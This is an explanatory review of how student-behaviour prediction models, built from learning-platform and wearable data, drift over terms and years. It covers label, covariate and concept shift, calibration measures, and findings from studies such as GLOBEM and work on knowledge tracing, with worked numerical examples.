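# Concept drift and calibration in student behaviour models that are retrained during a semester

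## What do these models predict, and what does it mean for a prediction to be calibrated?

A behavioural prediction model is a classifier that uses records of what a person has done to estimate the probability that they will do or experience something next. Universities use such models to find students who may stop working, fail a course or drop out, and researchers have built similar ones for stress and depression. The inputs are mostly by-products of student life, such as clicks on a course website, grades, hand-in dates, steps, sleep and phone use. The model might estimate a 30% chance that a student will not open the course site next week, and a tutor or support team then decides what to do.

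A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. If it assigns a 30% probability to an outcome in each of 1,000 cases, the outcome should occur in about 300 of them. Students behave differently in week ten than in week two, and this year's students differ from last year's, so a model that was well calibrated at launch can become miscalibrated. The usual remedy is to retrain it on newer data. How soon retraining can help depends on what the model predicts, because it requires known outcomes, and some are not known for months.

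### From clicks to an update

At regular intervals, often weekly, software summarises each student's recent records as a set of features, which the model converts into a probability. If the probability reaches a threshold, the system raises an alert, and someone may offer the student support. Once the outcome is known, it becomes the label for that prediction, and the labelled case can be used to update the model.

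Learning platforms, the websites where students read course materials and hand in work, are one main source of data. Otoo-Arthur and van Zyl (2026), in *A Time-Synchronous Prequential Evaluation Framework for Next-Week Student Disengagement Prediction*, used nearly seven million events logged by the platform Moodle at a South African public university from 2013 to 2019. For each student, course and week, they computed 22 features, including the week's views and submissions, average activity over the latest four weeks, and the longest run of inactive weeks so far. Their models use these features to estimate the probability that a student who was active this week will do nothing on the course site next week. The outcome is known seven days later, and only then can it be used to update the models. Testing in this order (predict, wait for the outcome, score the prediction, then update) is called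 prequential evaluation. The study replayed old logs, so no tutor saw an alert and the support step is missing.

At the Open University, a British distance-learning institution, tutors see the predictions and decide whom to contact. *Usage of Early Alerts Indicators on two level 1 modules* (Calvert, 2019) followed volunteer tutors who, after looking at the scores, contacted between zero and five students per group by email or telephone. Pass rates did not differ consistently between their groups and other tutors' groups. A support team at Massey University in New Zealand works from daily estimates of each student's probability of completing their qualification. *Stabilising Learner Trajectories* (Susnjak, Bakhshov and Mathrani, 2025) compared 1,859 students there who had received support by email, telephone or text message with similar students who had not, and found that the supported students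 failed fewer courses. Nobody assigned the support at random, so an unrecorded difference such as motivation could account for part of the gap. If the effect is real, alerts change the outcomes that later become training labels.

Phones and wearables are the other main source of data. In *GLOBEM Dataset*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) followed 497 students at a US university through one or more ten-week spring terms between 2018 and 2021. A phone app recorded location, screen use, calls and nearby Bluetooth devices, and a Fitbit recorded steps and sleep. The researchers computed features for every day but had only about twelve depression labels per person, which came from short weekly mental health surveys and longer ones before and after the term.

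A wearable can also run most of the cycle within minutes. Ta, Salgin and colleagues (2025) lent an Apple Watch to each participant in a 12-week trial, which 117 students completed (*Real-Time Stress Monitoring, Detection, and Management in College Students*). When heart-rate data suggested stress, the watch prompted the student to confirm it, which provided a label almost immediately. Students in the treatment group could then start breathing exercises or book counselling at once. The trial tested this support, not retraining. Much of the other research on wearables is less directly connected to campus life. Sathyanarayana, Amin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 studies of stress detection in college-age students (*Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools*). They found that 84 of the studies reused existing datasets, and about 80% of those 84 relied on the same dataset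 of 15 participants.

### Outcomes that arrive in time, and outcomes that do not

Label delay is the time between a prediction and when its outcome is known. For next-week inactivity it is seven days. A model that makes its first predictions at the end of week 1 has labels for them at the end of week 2, and halfway through a twelve-week term it has five rounds of labels from the students it is scoring. The delay is similarly short for stress when students answer regular surveys. Bloomfield, Fudolig and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting stress in first-year college students using sleep data from wearable devices*, matched sleep data from a ring to weekly stress questionnaires for 525 students over one autumn semester, so each week's data had its label within days.

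*When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (Lê, Abel and Laforge, 2026) predicted whether each of 32,593 enrolments in a public Open University dataset would end in a pass, using only records available by a given day. It measured ranking by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen student who passes above a randomly chosen one who does not; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best AUC rose from 0.715 on day 7 to 0.860 on day 56. Every model trained on labels from courses that had already finished, so all of that gain comes from richer features. A university in the middle of a course would have no such labels for its current students. The paper also split the enrolments at random, which mixes course runs, so the figures do not measure how well a model predicts for a new cohort.

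Including later records in the data for an early prediction can greatly inflate a model's score. When Lê and colleagues deliberately added later information, mostly assessment results, to the day-7 features, one model's AUC rose from 0.715 to 0.967. A published score for an "early" prediction is therefore worth little unless readers know how later information was excluded.

Pythia, a service deployed at Siberian Federal University, illustrates this delay. It collects Moodle data weekly and shows staff a traffic-light display of who is likely to fail at least one course. Kustitskaya, Esin and Noskov (2025), in *Model Drift in Deployed Machine Learning Models for Predicting Learning Success*, point out that even if the link between behaviour and failure changes gradually, the prediction errors can be observed only after the exams. Correcting the model then can help next term's students, but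 it is too late for those whose results it predicted wrongly. For Massey's target, completion of a whole qualification, the outcome may not be known for years.

Withdrawals reduce the problem slightly, because a student who formally leaves in week 4 can be labelled that week. But these early labels are all withdrawals, so an update that used only them would include no students who passed.

Universities can predict an outcome that comes sooner. Calvert describes two models that the Open University runs side by side. One predicts each week whether a student will submit the next assignment, and the other predicts whether the student will pass the module. Staff recalculated the pass model's weights once a year. Predicting a nearer outcome does not by itself mean that a model is updated during term. The Open University's *OU Analyse* page describes models that its developers build from earlier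 runs of a course and then apply to the current one.

*Ouroboros* (Hlosta, Zdrahal and Zendulka, 2017) trains only on data from the running course, so it can also make predictions for new courses with no history. If the first assignment is due in a few days, the method takes each student's activity up to the same number of days ago and labels the student by whether they have submitted the assignment since then. It fits a model to this data and applies it to the students who have not yet submitted. This assumes that students who submit at the last minute behave beforehand like those who submit early, which may not be true. Missing the first assignment is a very good proxy for failing the course, since on average across seven courses about 95% of the students who missed it went on to fail. However, 1,392 students in the data submitted the assignment, failed it and then failed the course, and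 even a perfect model of submission would not have flagged them.

### A perfect ranking with the wrong probabilities

Discrimination is how well a model ranks cases that occur above cases that do not, which is what the AUC measures. A model can discriminate flawlessly and be badly calibrated. Take 100 students, 20 of whom will go inactive next week, and two invented sets of scores for them:

| Students | Next week | Scores that are too low | Scores that are too high |
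|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | inactive | 60% | 95% |
| 12 | inactive | 30% | 85% |
| 30 | active | 10% | 55% |
| 50 | active | 2% | 10% |

Each set places every student who goes inactive above every student who stays active, so the AUC is 1 both times. But the low scores add up to 12.4 expected cases and the high scores to 39.3, when the true number is 20. If the system raises an alert at a threshold probability of 50%, the low scores produce 8 alerts and miss 12 cases. The high scores produce 50 alerts and miss no cases, but 30 of the alerts send staff to students who would have stayed active anyway.

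Better thresholds would be 20% for the low scores and 70% for the high ones, each of which would separate its set perfectly. The university can find these thresholds only after it knows the outcomes, and has to find them again whenever the scores drift.

Real scores for the two outcomes overlap, so a higher threshold produces fewer alerts but misses more cases. Otoo-Arthur and van Zyl evaluated their models on 49,329 predictions, 18,588 of which were followed by inactivity. At a threshold of 30%, one of the models raised about 24,600 alerts and missed about 4,650 cases. At 50%, it raised about 13,600 and missed about 9,000.

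Which of these is preferable depends on how much harm a needless alert does compared with a missed case. Suppose a needless phone call does one unit of harm and missing a student does four. Calling a student with probability *p* of going inactive avoids an expected harm of 4*p* and causes an expected harm of 1 − *p*, so the call is worth making whenever *p* is above 20%. This threshold works only if the predicted probabilities are calibrated. A service that phones the fifty highest-ranked students each week needs only the ranking, but without calibration its staff will not know how many of the fifty to expect to go inactive.

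A model can also be calibrated without discriminating between students. In the study by Bloomfield and colleagues, 64% of the weekly survey responses indicated moderate-to-high stress. A model that gave every student a 64% chance of moderate-to-high stress every week would have been calibrated over that semester as a whole, but useless for choosing whom to help. Its predictions would probably have been too low early on and too high towards the end, because average stress scores fell over time.

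The Brier score, a common measure, depends on both calibration and how well a model separates students with different outcomes. It is the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1, so lower is better. Lê and colleagues list it under calibration and report an improvement from 0.213 on day 7 to 0.151 on day 56. But their AUC rose over the same weeks, which indicates better separation, so the lower Brier score does not by itself show that the probabilities became better calibrated.

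### What can change between one term and the next

Write *X* for a student's features and *Y* for the outcome. The joint distribution of the two, which is what a model's training data sample, factorises as

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X).

P(X) describes how common each pattern of behaviour is. P(Y|X), which the model estimates, is the probability of the outcome given the behaviour. Kustitskaya and colleagues use this factorisation to classify the ways in which new data can differ from old.

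Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, a course admits more part-time students, who log in less often, but a student who logs in twice a week runs the same risk of failing as before. Such a shift may do no harm, but it makes the predictions worse overall if the model fitted infrequent users poorly, because there are now more of them.

Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X). For example, if a lecturer makes all the recordings downloadable in week 5, a student with few clicks may now be studying hard offline. The same features then indicate a lower risk than before, so the old probabilities are too high for those students, however well the model once fitted. A university can detect a change in P(X) in the week it happens because it needs only the logs, but confirming a change in P(Y|X) requires labels, which arrive only after the label delay.

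Label shift is a change in P(Y), how common the outcome is, while P(X|Y) stays the same. Failing and passing students each behave as they did before, but the proportion who fail changes. Suppose 60% of students who will fail have a quiet third week, as do 10% of those who will pass. If 20 in 100 students fail, the quiet students are 12 who fail and 8 who pass, so a quiet student has a 60% risk of failing. If an easier exam reduces failures to 10 in 100, the quiet students are 6 who fail and 9 who pass. Their risk is now 40%, but a model trained on the earlier year would still predict 60%.

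*Cross-Course Generalizability of SRL-Aligned Predictive Models Using Digital Learning Traces* (2026) reports a similar problem with models moved between universities rather than between years. The models consistently overestimated risk in a course at the second university, and the study attributes the inflated probabilities to that course's much lower share of at-risk students.

A label shift can also be a concept drift. In the quiet-week example, P(Y|X) fell from 60% to 40%, which meets the definition of concept drift. The separate name is useful because the error has a simple form, and someone who knows the new failure rate can correct for it without relearning how behaviour relates to failure. Kustitskaya and colleagues define label drift more loosely, as any change in P(Y), even if P(X|Y) also changes. The simple correction does not work for every case under their definition.

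A university can respond by changing the model or by changing only its output. Full retraining fits the model from scratch on a chosen stretch of past data, as Kustitskaya and colleagues now do once a year for one of Pythia's models. Incremental retraining updates the deployed model as new labelled data arrive, with or without keeping the old data. Otoo-Arthur and van Zyl did this with each batch of outcomes. Recalibration leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its probabilities with a second, simple function, which could lower the 60% for a quiet third week to 40% without changing the students' ranking.

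## How much does student behaviour change, and how much accuracy do fixed models lose?

Students' habits drift during an academic year, but the average changes recorded by wearables are small. Models lose more accuracy when they are trained in one year and used in another, though the size of the loss varies widely. Some models rank students' answers almost as well after four years, while some depression detectors do no better than guessing in any year other than the one they were trained on.

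### From week 1 to week 33

In *A Formative Study of Brief Affective Text*, Harry, Hidalgo and colleagues (2026) followed 458 first-year students at the University of Vermont through the 33 weeks of the 2023–24 academic year. The students wore Oura rings, which record sleep, heart rate and movement. The researchers fitted a straight-line trend to each measure, allowing each student a different starting level. They estimated that daily steps fell by 6%, from 11,455 in week 1 to 10,777 in week 33. Sleep efficiency, the share of time in bed spent asleep, fell from 88.1% to 87.5%. Heart-rate variability during sleep, a measure sensitive to stress, fell from 66.9 to 63.4 milliseconds. Students also took about a minute longer to fall asleep, but how long they slept did not change.

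These trends are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are small compared with the differences among students. Steps declined by 0.19 standard deviations, sleep efficiency by 0.17, and heart-rate variability by 0.11. The week of the year accounts for about 0.3% of the variation in steps and less than 0.1% of the variation in heart-rate variability.

The effect of this decline on a classifier depends on how heavily the classifier relies on step count. Suppose a model in which one standard deviation fewer steps doubles the odds of the outcome. A student with a 30% risk in week 1 who follows the average decline would have a predicted risk of 33% in week 33. That rise is an error only if fewer steps no longer indicate a higher risk. A covariate shift of this size would do little harm by itself, but simultaneous shifts in several features could do more.

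The shift is larger for a model that compares students with their own past. About 69% of the variation in steps and 91% of the variation in heart-rate variability comes from differences between students, so each student's own readings vary less than readings across the whole group. The declines in steps and heart-rate variability are roughly 0.34 and 0.39 of a within-student standard deviation, respectively.

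A straight line also cannot show changes during exam weeks or the winter break. Three of the four groups in the study took part in therapy, exercise or nature programmes, which may have slowed the decline. These averages do not show whether 9,000 steps a day is associated with the same stress level in April as in October.

### Five years of answers to exercises

The most detailed measurements of accuracy loss across years come from knowledge tracing, which predicts whether a student will answer the next exercise correctly. In *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models*, Lee, Frenk and colleagues (2025) used records from an online exercise platform for the five school years from 2019–20 to 2023–24. From each year they drew ten samples of 50,000 assignment logs, each log covering one student's work on one problem set. They trained a model on each sample and tested it, without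 retraining, on the other nine samples from the same year and on later years.

They compared four kinds of model. Bayesian Knowledge Tracing treats a skill as either mastered or not, and updates the probability of mastery after every answer. Performance Factors Analysis is a logistic regression on the number of right and wrong answers so far. Deep Knowledge Tracing feeds the sequence of answers to a recurrent neural network. Self-Attentive Knowledge Tracing uses attention, which weighs each earlier answer by its relevance to the next one. The researchers built two attention models, one that represents exercises only by the skill they practise and one that represents each exercise separately.

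The table gives their fitted straight lines for the AUC and for log loss, a measure of the probabilities for which lower is better.

| Model | Parameters | AUC in training year | AUC change per year | Log loss in training year | Log loss change per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Knowledge Tracing | 2,012 | 0.842 | −0.010 | 0.433 | +0.016 |
| Performance Factors Analysis | 1,208 | 0.729 | −0.015 | 0.562 | +0.022 |
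| Deep Knowledge Tracing | 734,026 | 0.743 | −0.020 | 0.545 | +0.018 |
| Attention, by skill | 262,982 | 0.879 | −0.028 | 0.378 | +0.041 |
| Attention, by exercise | 12,400,658 | 0.921 | −0.049 | 0.312 | +0.086 |

Over four years, Bayesian Knowledge Tracing lost about 0.03 of AUC and the exercise-level attention model lost about 0.17. On the fitted lines, both attention models had a higher AUC than Bayesian Knowledge Tracing for about two years and a lower AUC after that.

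The log-loss results are more worrying for anyone who uses the probabilities. Log loss is the average of −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability that the model gave to what happened. If a student answers correctly, a prediction of 90% gives a loss of 0.11 and a prediction of 10% gives 2.30, so confident mistakes raise the average sharply. The exercise-level model's log loss rose by about 0.3 over four years, to roughly 0.61. In the final year 66% of answers were correct, and predicting 66% every time would have scored 0.64, so the model's probabilities were by then hardly more useful than that constant.

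The old attention model still had an AUC of about 0.75, as good as Deep Knowledge Tracing achieved in its own training year with a log loss of 0.545. The attention model's log loss was worse, most likely because it had become miscalibrated. However, Lee and colleagues did not measure calibration directly, and log loss also depends somewhat on how common correct answers are in a given year.

These five years were unusual. The platform had 437,500 students in 2020–21 and 50,896 in 2023–24, and the share of correct answers fell every year, from 72.8% to 66.0%. Only 2019–20 and 2023–24 are four years apart, and 2019–20 includes the start of the pandemic. The decline of three of the models seemed to level off towards the end, but the evidence for this comes largely from that one pair of years.

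### University courses before and during Covid

Losses in university courses can be much smaller. In *Explainable Learning Analytics*, Tiukhova, Vemuri and colleagues (2024) predicted who would pass two first-year courses in Belgium, each with about 700 students a year, from 2018–19 to 2020–21. They used eight algorithms and measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of passing students and the share of failing students that a model classifies correctly. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure.

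The accountancy course ran in the autumn, so the pandemic affected neither of its first two years. Even so, 10 of the 16 features had a different distribution in the second year, but the previous year's model lost no statistically significant accuracy with most of the algorithms. In 2020–21, when Covid restrictions covered the whole course, 14 features shifted, and refitting on that year's data significantly improved five of the eight algorithms. The other course, Global Economics, ran in the spring, and the first lockdown came in its second year. That year 13 features shifted, but most algorithms showed neither a significant loss nor a significant gain from refitting.

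A shift in the inputs is thus poor evidence that a model has stopped working. But the significance tests compared only ten splits of the data and used a strict threshold, so they could easily miss a moderate loss. The distribution of predictions also changed markedly in almost every comparison. Balanced accuracy can hide such a change because it depends only on which side of the cutoff each prediction falls. Like the knowledge-tracing study, this one replayed old records and did not follow a live service such as Pythia.

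In *Evaluation of early student performance prediction given concept drift*, Sonnleitner, Madou and colleagues (2025) also studied a period when Covid changed study habits. They found that LASSO, a linear regression that shrinks the weights of weak features and drops many of them, outperformed several machine-learning models. A linear regression on two handcrafted features was more accurate than commonly used complex models with large feature sets, and its predictions were much less biased. They recommend such models as a benchmark and as a fallback when drift is severe.

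### Sixteen years of gaming the system

*Evaluating Gaming Detector Model Robustness Over Time* (Levin, Baker and colleagues, 2022) tested whether old detectors of "gaming" still work on newer data from Cognitive Tutor, a mathematics program for schools now called MATHia. Some students game the program by clicking through hints until the answer appears, or by entering 1, 2, 3 and so on until a number is right. The researchers trained detectors on 18,737 labelled clips of student activity from 2005–06 and tested them on 594 clips from 2021. They also trained new detectors on the 2021 clips. The table gives the AUC of each detector.

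| Algorithm | Trained and tested on old data | Trained on old, tested on new | Trained and tested on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.736 | 0.716 | 0.738 |
| Random forest | 0.784 | 0.509 | 0.929 |
| Neural network | 0.649 | 0.398 | 0.879 |
| XGBoost | 0.763 | 0.333 | 0.921 |

The single decision tree's performance barely changed, while the random forest, which averages many trees, dropped to chance level. XGBoost, which adds up many small trees, did worse than chance, scoring a gaming clip below a non-gaming one two times out of three. Only 31 of the new clips showed gaming, so the old detectors' AUCs on new data have a margin of error of roughly 0.1 either way, but this is too small to explain the gap between the single tree and the other two models. The single tree still did far worse than a random forest trained on 2021 data, even though there were so few new labels.

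### Phone sensing, where there was little accuracy to lose

Behaviour changed far more over the four years of the GLOBEM data than in the ring study. Daily steps in 2020 and 2021 were almost half what they had been before the pandemic. When Xu and colleagues gave a small random forest the daily features of 100 students, it correctly identified the year a day's data came from 91% of the time.

They tested 18 algorithms for detecting depression, again using balanced accuracy. Within a single year, the best algorithm scored 0.691. When trained on three of the years and tested on the fourth, it scored 0.502, about the same as guessing. The best result for a new year was 0.547, from a neural network called Reorder that first learns to put shuffled stretches of behaviour back in order. Most of the algorithms scored below 0.6 even within one year, so their accuracy could not fall much further before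 reaching chance.

*TimeSRL* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) improved on this modestly. It used a language model to describe two weeks of sensor data in words, then predict the student's anxiety or depression score from that description alone. The model was trained by rewarding descriptions that led to accurate predictions, and each test used data from a year excluded from its training data. On a scale from 0 to 6, its average error for anxiety was 1.24 points, compared with 1.29 for Reorder and 1.35 for linear regression. For depression, the errors were 1.22, 1.26 and 1.34, respectively.

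The comparison does not include a constant baseline, such as predicting the typical score for every student, so it is hard to judge how much any of these methods captures about an individual student. The errors also cannot be compared with the balanced accuracies from 2022. Reorder is the link between the two studies, and the improvement on it is 3 to 4%.

Another approach avoids training on student data. In *OAK-Mind*, Ji, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave a general-purpose language model published findings on behaviour and mental health, a student's earlier symptom score, and sensor data from two periods at least 50 days apart. The model classified the student's symptoms as improved, unchanged or worsened. On 124 students from GLOBEM, its accuracy for depression was 56%, compared with 47% for the best trained model and 45% for always answering "unchanged". For anxiety, the figures were 45%,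 44% and 42%.

The researchers split the data by student, not by year, so these results do not measure how accuracy changes over time. A system like this has no training window to go out of date, but its assumptions can still fail. For example, its instructions include a finding that links more time at home with higher anxiety, which may not hold in a lockdown, when nearly everyone stays at home.

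### Did the models go stale, or were they never that good?

A model can score worse in a new year without any drift if its original score was too high. Testing on new cases from the training year rules out simple memorisation of the training examples, but if those cases involve the same students, classes or exercises, overfitting to them can still inflate the score.

In both of the datasets with the steepest falls, models may have benefited from being tested on students they had trained on. Lee and colleagues sampled assignment logs rather than students. In 2023–24 the average student had about ten logs, and each sample contained roughly a tenth of all logs, so a typical student would appear in both the training and test samples. For the single-year GLOBEM test, Xu and colleagues trained on the first 80% of every student's data and tested on the rest. People's routines are distinctive enough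 that a classifier given 50 days of data from each of 705 participants could later identify the right person for 46% of the test data. A depression detector could therefore partly recognise students and repeat their earlier labels, which would not work for new students.

The timing of the losses helps to separate overfitting from drift. Overfitting to one year should cause a single drop when the model is applied to any other year, whereas drift should cause larger losses the further that year is from the training year. The exercise-level attention model declined most steeply in the first year, which fits overfitting, but both attention models kept getting worse every year, which overfitting alone does not explain. Overfitting might account for much of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing's loss, which was small and levelled off.

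Testing a model on the same students in a different year helps separate the effect of time from the effect of new students. Reorder scored 0.626 within one year, 0.573 when trained and tested on the same returning students in different years, and 0.547 on a new year's whole group. The score seems to fall over time even when the model was trained on the same students, although fewer students took part in more than one year and the uncertainty is about 0.03. When Levin and colleagues tested their old detectors on old data, they kept each student's data in either the training set or the test set, so familiarity with the students cannot explain why the random forest fell from 0.784 to 0.509.

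The Covid comparison by Sonnleitner and colleagues is harder to interpret. They point out that complex models can fail because of concept drift or because they have too many features for a small sample. Either could explain why a two-feature regression succeeded.

### When the platform changes and the student does not

Changes in software or course design can also cause concept drift, but the right fix may be to redefine a feature rather than relearn how students behave.

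In the mathematics tutor, for example, asking for a hint at the first attempt counted as a wrong answer in 2005 and lowered the program's estimate of the student's skill. By 2021 only the last hint, which gives the answer, had that effect, and the program made students wait a few seconds between hints. The detectors used hint requests, response times and the skill estimate as inputs, so a student who behaved exactly as in 2005 would have produced different inputs in 2021.

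Course websites can cause the same problem. On the platform in the Belgian study, opening one folder also created a record of opening every folder inside it, and Tiukhova and colleagues had to merge these records into single actions. If a software update stopped creating the extra records, click counts would fall even if nobody was studying less.

Relative features protect against some of this. If an update halves everyone's clicks, a student's position in the class stays the same. *Ranking-Based At-Risk Student Prediction Using Federated Learning and Differential Features* (2025) reports that, for models trained on 1,136 students in 12 courses, using relative instead of absolute values improved predictions in all five of the other courses tested. This supports the view that courses differ partly in their overall level of activity, though the test covered differences between courses, not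 between years.

But the platform cannot explain all of the change. The halving of daily steps in GLOBEM was a real change in how students lived. Rescaling each person's features to their own usual range made the years more alike, but a classifier could still tell them apart. In the exercise platform study, Lee and colleagues removed rarely used problem sets to limit the effect of new material, but their method cannot show whether performance fell because the students, the curriculum or the software had changed.

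### Do simpler models age better?

Simple models did well in several of these studies, but the number of parameters is a poor guide to how quickly a model loses accuracy. Deep Knowledge Tracing has nearly three times as many parameters as the skill-level attention model, yet its AUC fell more slowly. Lee and colleagues suspect that attention causes the faster decline. Attention can link an answer to much earlier ones, and these links may depend on the order in which a course teaches its skills, which can change the following year. They did not examine what the attention models had learned, so this explanation is a conjecture.

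Their two attention models can be compared more closely because they share a design and differ mainly in their inputs. The model that represents every exercise separately lost AUC almost twice as fast as the one that uses only skills. This suggests that a model loses accuracy quickly when it relies on fine details of one year's material. Large models often learn more of these details, but not always.

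The phone data support that reading. In Fan and colleagues' tests, linear regression matched or beat both XGBoost and a standard neural network on average, for both outcomes and in both datasets. But Reorder and the language model, which are far more complex than any regression, did even better. Both are designed to capture patterns of behaviour that carry over to new groups, rather than the exact numbers of one group. Complexity didn't decide the outcome in the Belgian courses either, where most algorithms of every kind stayed accurate when there was no major disruption.

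A simple model is therefore a sensible benchmark and a good fallback when conditions change suddenly, but the evidence does not show that simpler models always stay accurate for longer. This evidence covers only fixed models, not how a model's capacity affects retraining on corrupted labels.

The choice of model also depends on how long it will be used without refitting. According to the fitted lines for the exercise platform, the exercise-level attention model still outperforms Bayesian Knowledge Tracing one year after training, with an AUC of 0.87 against 0.83 and a log loss of 0.40 against 0.45. The true lead is probably smaller, because a straight line understates the steep fall in the first year. A service that refits its model every summer might reasonably prefer the attention model, but one that expects to keep the same model for four years would do better with Bayesian Knowledge Tracing.

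## How does drift make predicted probabilities wrong, and how can this be detected during a semester?

Each kind of shift affects calibration differently. Label shift moves every probability in the same direction, by an amount that can be calculated with a simple formula. Covariate shift does no harm if the model's probabilities were already right for the kinds of students who have become more common. Concept drift can make probabilities too high or too low, and it may do so without any visible change in the inputs. A university has to compare predicted probabilities with outcomes to check whether they are still right, but a single class produces few outcomes each week.

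### When the failure rate changes

The effect of a label shift is easiest to calculate in odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. By Bayes' theorem, a student's odds of failing equal the odds for the whole class multiplied by a ratio: how common the student's behaviour is among those who fail, divided by how common it is among those who pass. Under label shift this ratio stays the same, and only the odds for the whole class change. If the failure rate was *p* in the training data and is now *q*, the correct odds for each student are

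new odds = old odds × [q / (1 − q)] ÷ [p / (1 − p)].

Suppose that 20% of students failed in the training data and 30% will fail this term. The odds of failing rise from 0.25 to 0.43, a factor of 1.71. If the model gives a student a 0.40 probability of failing, the odds are 0.67. Multiplying by 1.71 gives odds of 1.14, or a probability of 0.53, so the model's estimate is 13 percentage points too low. The error is smaller near the extremes, where 0.05 should be 0.08 and 0.80 should be 0.87.

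Lenders use the same correction for the risk that borrowers default. The correction multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, so it never changes the ranking. The label shift itself does not change the AUC either, as van Amsterdam (2024) proves in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*. A service that tracks only the AUC would therefore not detect the shift.

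*Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) illustrates that even a classifier with exactly the right probabilities for its training population still needs the correction. The correction does not remove errors the model already had. According to the derivation in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), an error in the log-odds keeps its size.

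The new failure rate alone also does not justify the figure of 0.53, which is right only if failing and passing students each behave as before. Tasche (2025) shows in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* that many adjustments can produce the same average. For example, if a model's predictions average 20%, multiplying them all by 1.5 raises the average to 30%, but a prediction of 0.40 becomes 0.60 rather than 0.53, and 0.80 becomes an impossible 1.20.

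### When the mix of students changes

A model stays calibrated under covariate shift if it gives the true risk for every combination of features. The error is then zero for each combination, so it does not matter how common each one becomes. Van Amsterdam proves this for new groups that contain only combinations found in the training data. The model's probabilities for other combinations may be far off because it was not trained on them.

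A model can be calibrated without meeting this standard. Suppose that half of the students who log in once a week are part-time, with a 10% risk of failing, and half are full-time, with a 30% risk. A model that gives no weight to enrolment status and assigns them all 20% is calibrated. If part-time students make up 80% of this group next year, and each kind of student has the same risk as before, only 14% of the group will fail, so 20% will be too high. The prediction was already wrong for both kinds of student, but the errors cancelled out when the two were equal in number.

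If the university does not record who studies part-time, the same event is concept drift, because the risk for a student who logs in once a week has fallen from 20% to 14%. Whether a change counts as covariate shift or concept drift therefore depends partly on which features the model receives.

Van Amsterdam distinguishes two kinds of medical model. The first predicts an effect from its causes, such as a future heart attack from age and cholesterol. The second predicts a cause from its effects, such as a current heart attack from chest pain. In theory, a new mix of patients should change the AUC but not the calibration of the first kind, and the calibration but not the AUC of the second. Data on 342 cardiovascular models fit the prediction about AUC. The variance of the relative change in AUC between the original and later studies was about eight times as large for models of future illness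 as for diagnostic models. But only 11 of the models were diagnostic, and the data included no measure of calibration.

Student models fit neither description well. Logging in may help a student learn, but motivation probably affects both clicks and grades. When inputs and outcome share a cause like this, a change in that cause can alter both calibration and the AUC.

### When the students who remain are different

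The mix of students that a model scores can change during a term even if no individual student's risk does. Suppose there are 1,000 active students, of whom 200 have a 50% risk of going inactive each week and 800 have a 5% risk, and that students who go inactive never return. In the first week, 100 high-risk and 40 low-risk students go inactive, a rate of 14%. That leaves 860 students, of whom 100 are high-risk. In the second week, 50 of those 100 and 38 of the other 760 go inactive, so the rate falls to 10.2%. In the third week it is 7.9%.

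A model that distinguishes the two groups and gives them probabilities of 50% and 5% stays calibrated throughout, but one that gives everyone 14% predicts 120 cases in the second week, when there are 88. Because the overall rate of inactivity falls even though the risk in each group stays the same, a falling rate is weak evidence that teaching has improved or that support is working. Real groups shrink less regularly because some students come back.

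### When the same behaviour means something else

No general formula gives the error that concept drift causes in predicted probabilities. For each pattern of behaviour, the error is the difference between the old risk and the new one, and it can be positive for some students and negative for others. In the downloadable recordings example, the risk falls for students with few clicks but may stay the same for everyone else.

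If P(Y|X) changes while P(X) stays the same, an analyst cannot detect the change from the inputs alone. Every statistic calculated from the features, or from the model's predictions, depends only on *X*, so its distribution also stays the same.

Monitoring that doesn't use outcomes can miss a large concept drift, as *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) showed with credit data. Solozobov trained a model on loans from 2008 and monitored it on 1.37 million loans from the next ten years. To simulate concept drift, the study reversed the recorded outcomes of up to a quarter of the loans without changing their features. All four label-free measures, which covered the features, the predicted probabilities and the model's confidence, stayed exactly the same because none of them used the outcomes.

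Often the inputs and what they indicate about a student's risk change together. For example, making recordings downloadable would reduce the number of clicks. Monitoring the inputs could detect this drop, but it could not establish whether students with few clicks were now at lower risk.

### Measures of calibration

A reliability diagram is the most direct check. An analyst sorts predictions into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and plots the share of cases in each bin where the predicted event occurred against the bin's average prediction. Points on the diagonal indicate good calibration, and points below it indicate probabilities that are too high.

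The calibration intercept and slope summarise the pattern in two numbers, *a* and *b*. The analyst fits

ln[P / (1 − P)] = a + b ln[f / (1 − f)],

where *f* is the model's probability and *P* is the actual one. Perfect calibration gives *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. The label shift from 20% to 30% gives *a* = ln 1.71 = 0.54 and leaves *b* at 1. A slope below 1 means that the probabilities are too extreme. When Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) fitted this curve to an image classifier in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, the slope was 0.17, and a score of 99% corresponded to an actual probability of only about 66%.

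Comparing the average prediction with the overall rate is simpler but can miss serious errors. Suppose a model predicts 20% for half of the students and 40% for the other half, but everyone's risk is now 30%. The average prediction is right, but the calibration slope is 0 because the predictions are no longer related to the students' actual risk.

The expected calibration error is the average gap between predictions and outcomes across the bins of a reliability diagram, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. Small samples inflate it, because chance gaps in either direction add to the total. If ten bins each hold ten students with risks close to 30%, the expected calibration error will be around 11 percentage points even if every predicted probability matches the student's true risk.

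The Brier score needs no bins, but it changes with the mix of students. In the example of the shrinking group, the model that correctly gives 50% and 5% has an expected Brier score of 0.088 in the first week and 0.071 in the second. The score improves only because fewer students with uncertain outcomes remain. Miscalibration can also have little effect on the score. Predicting 0.40 when the true risk is 0.53 adds only 0.018 to the expected score for that student.

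### How much can one week of data show?

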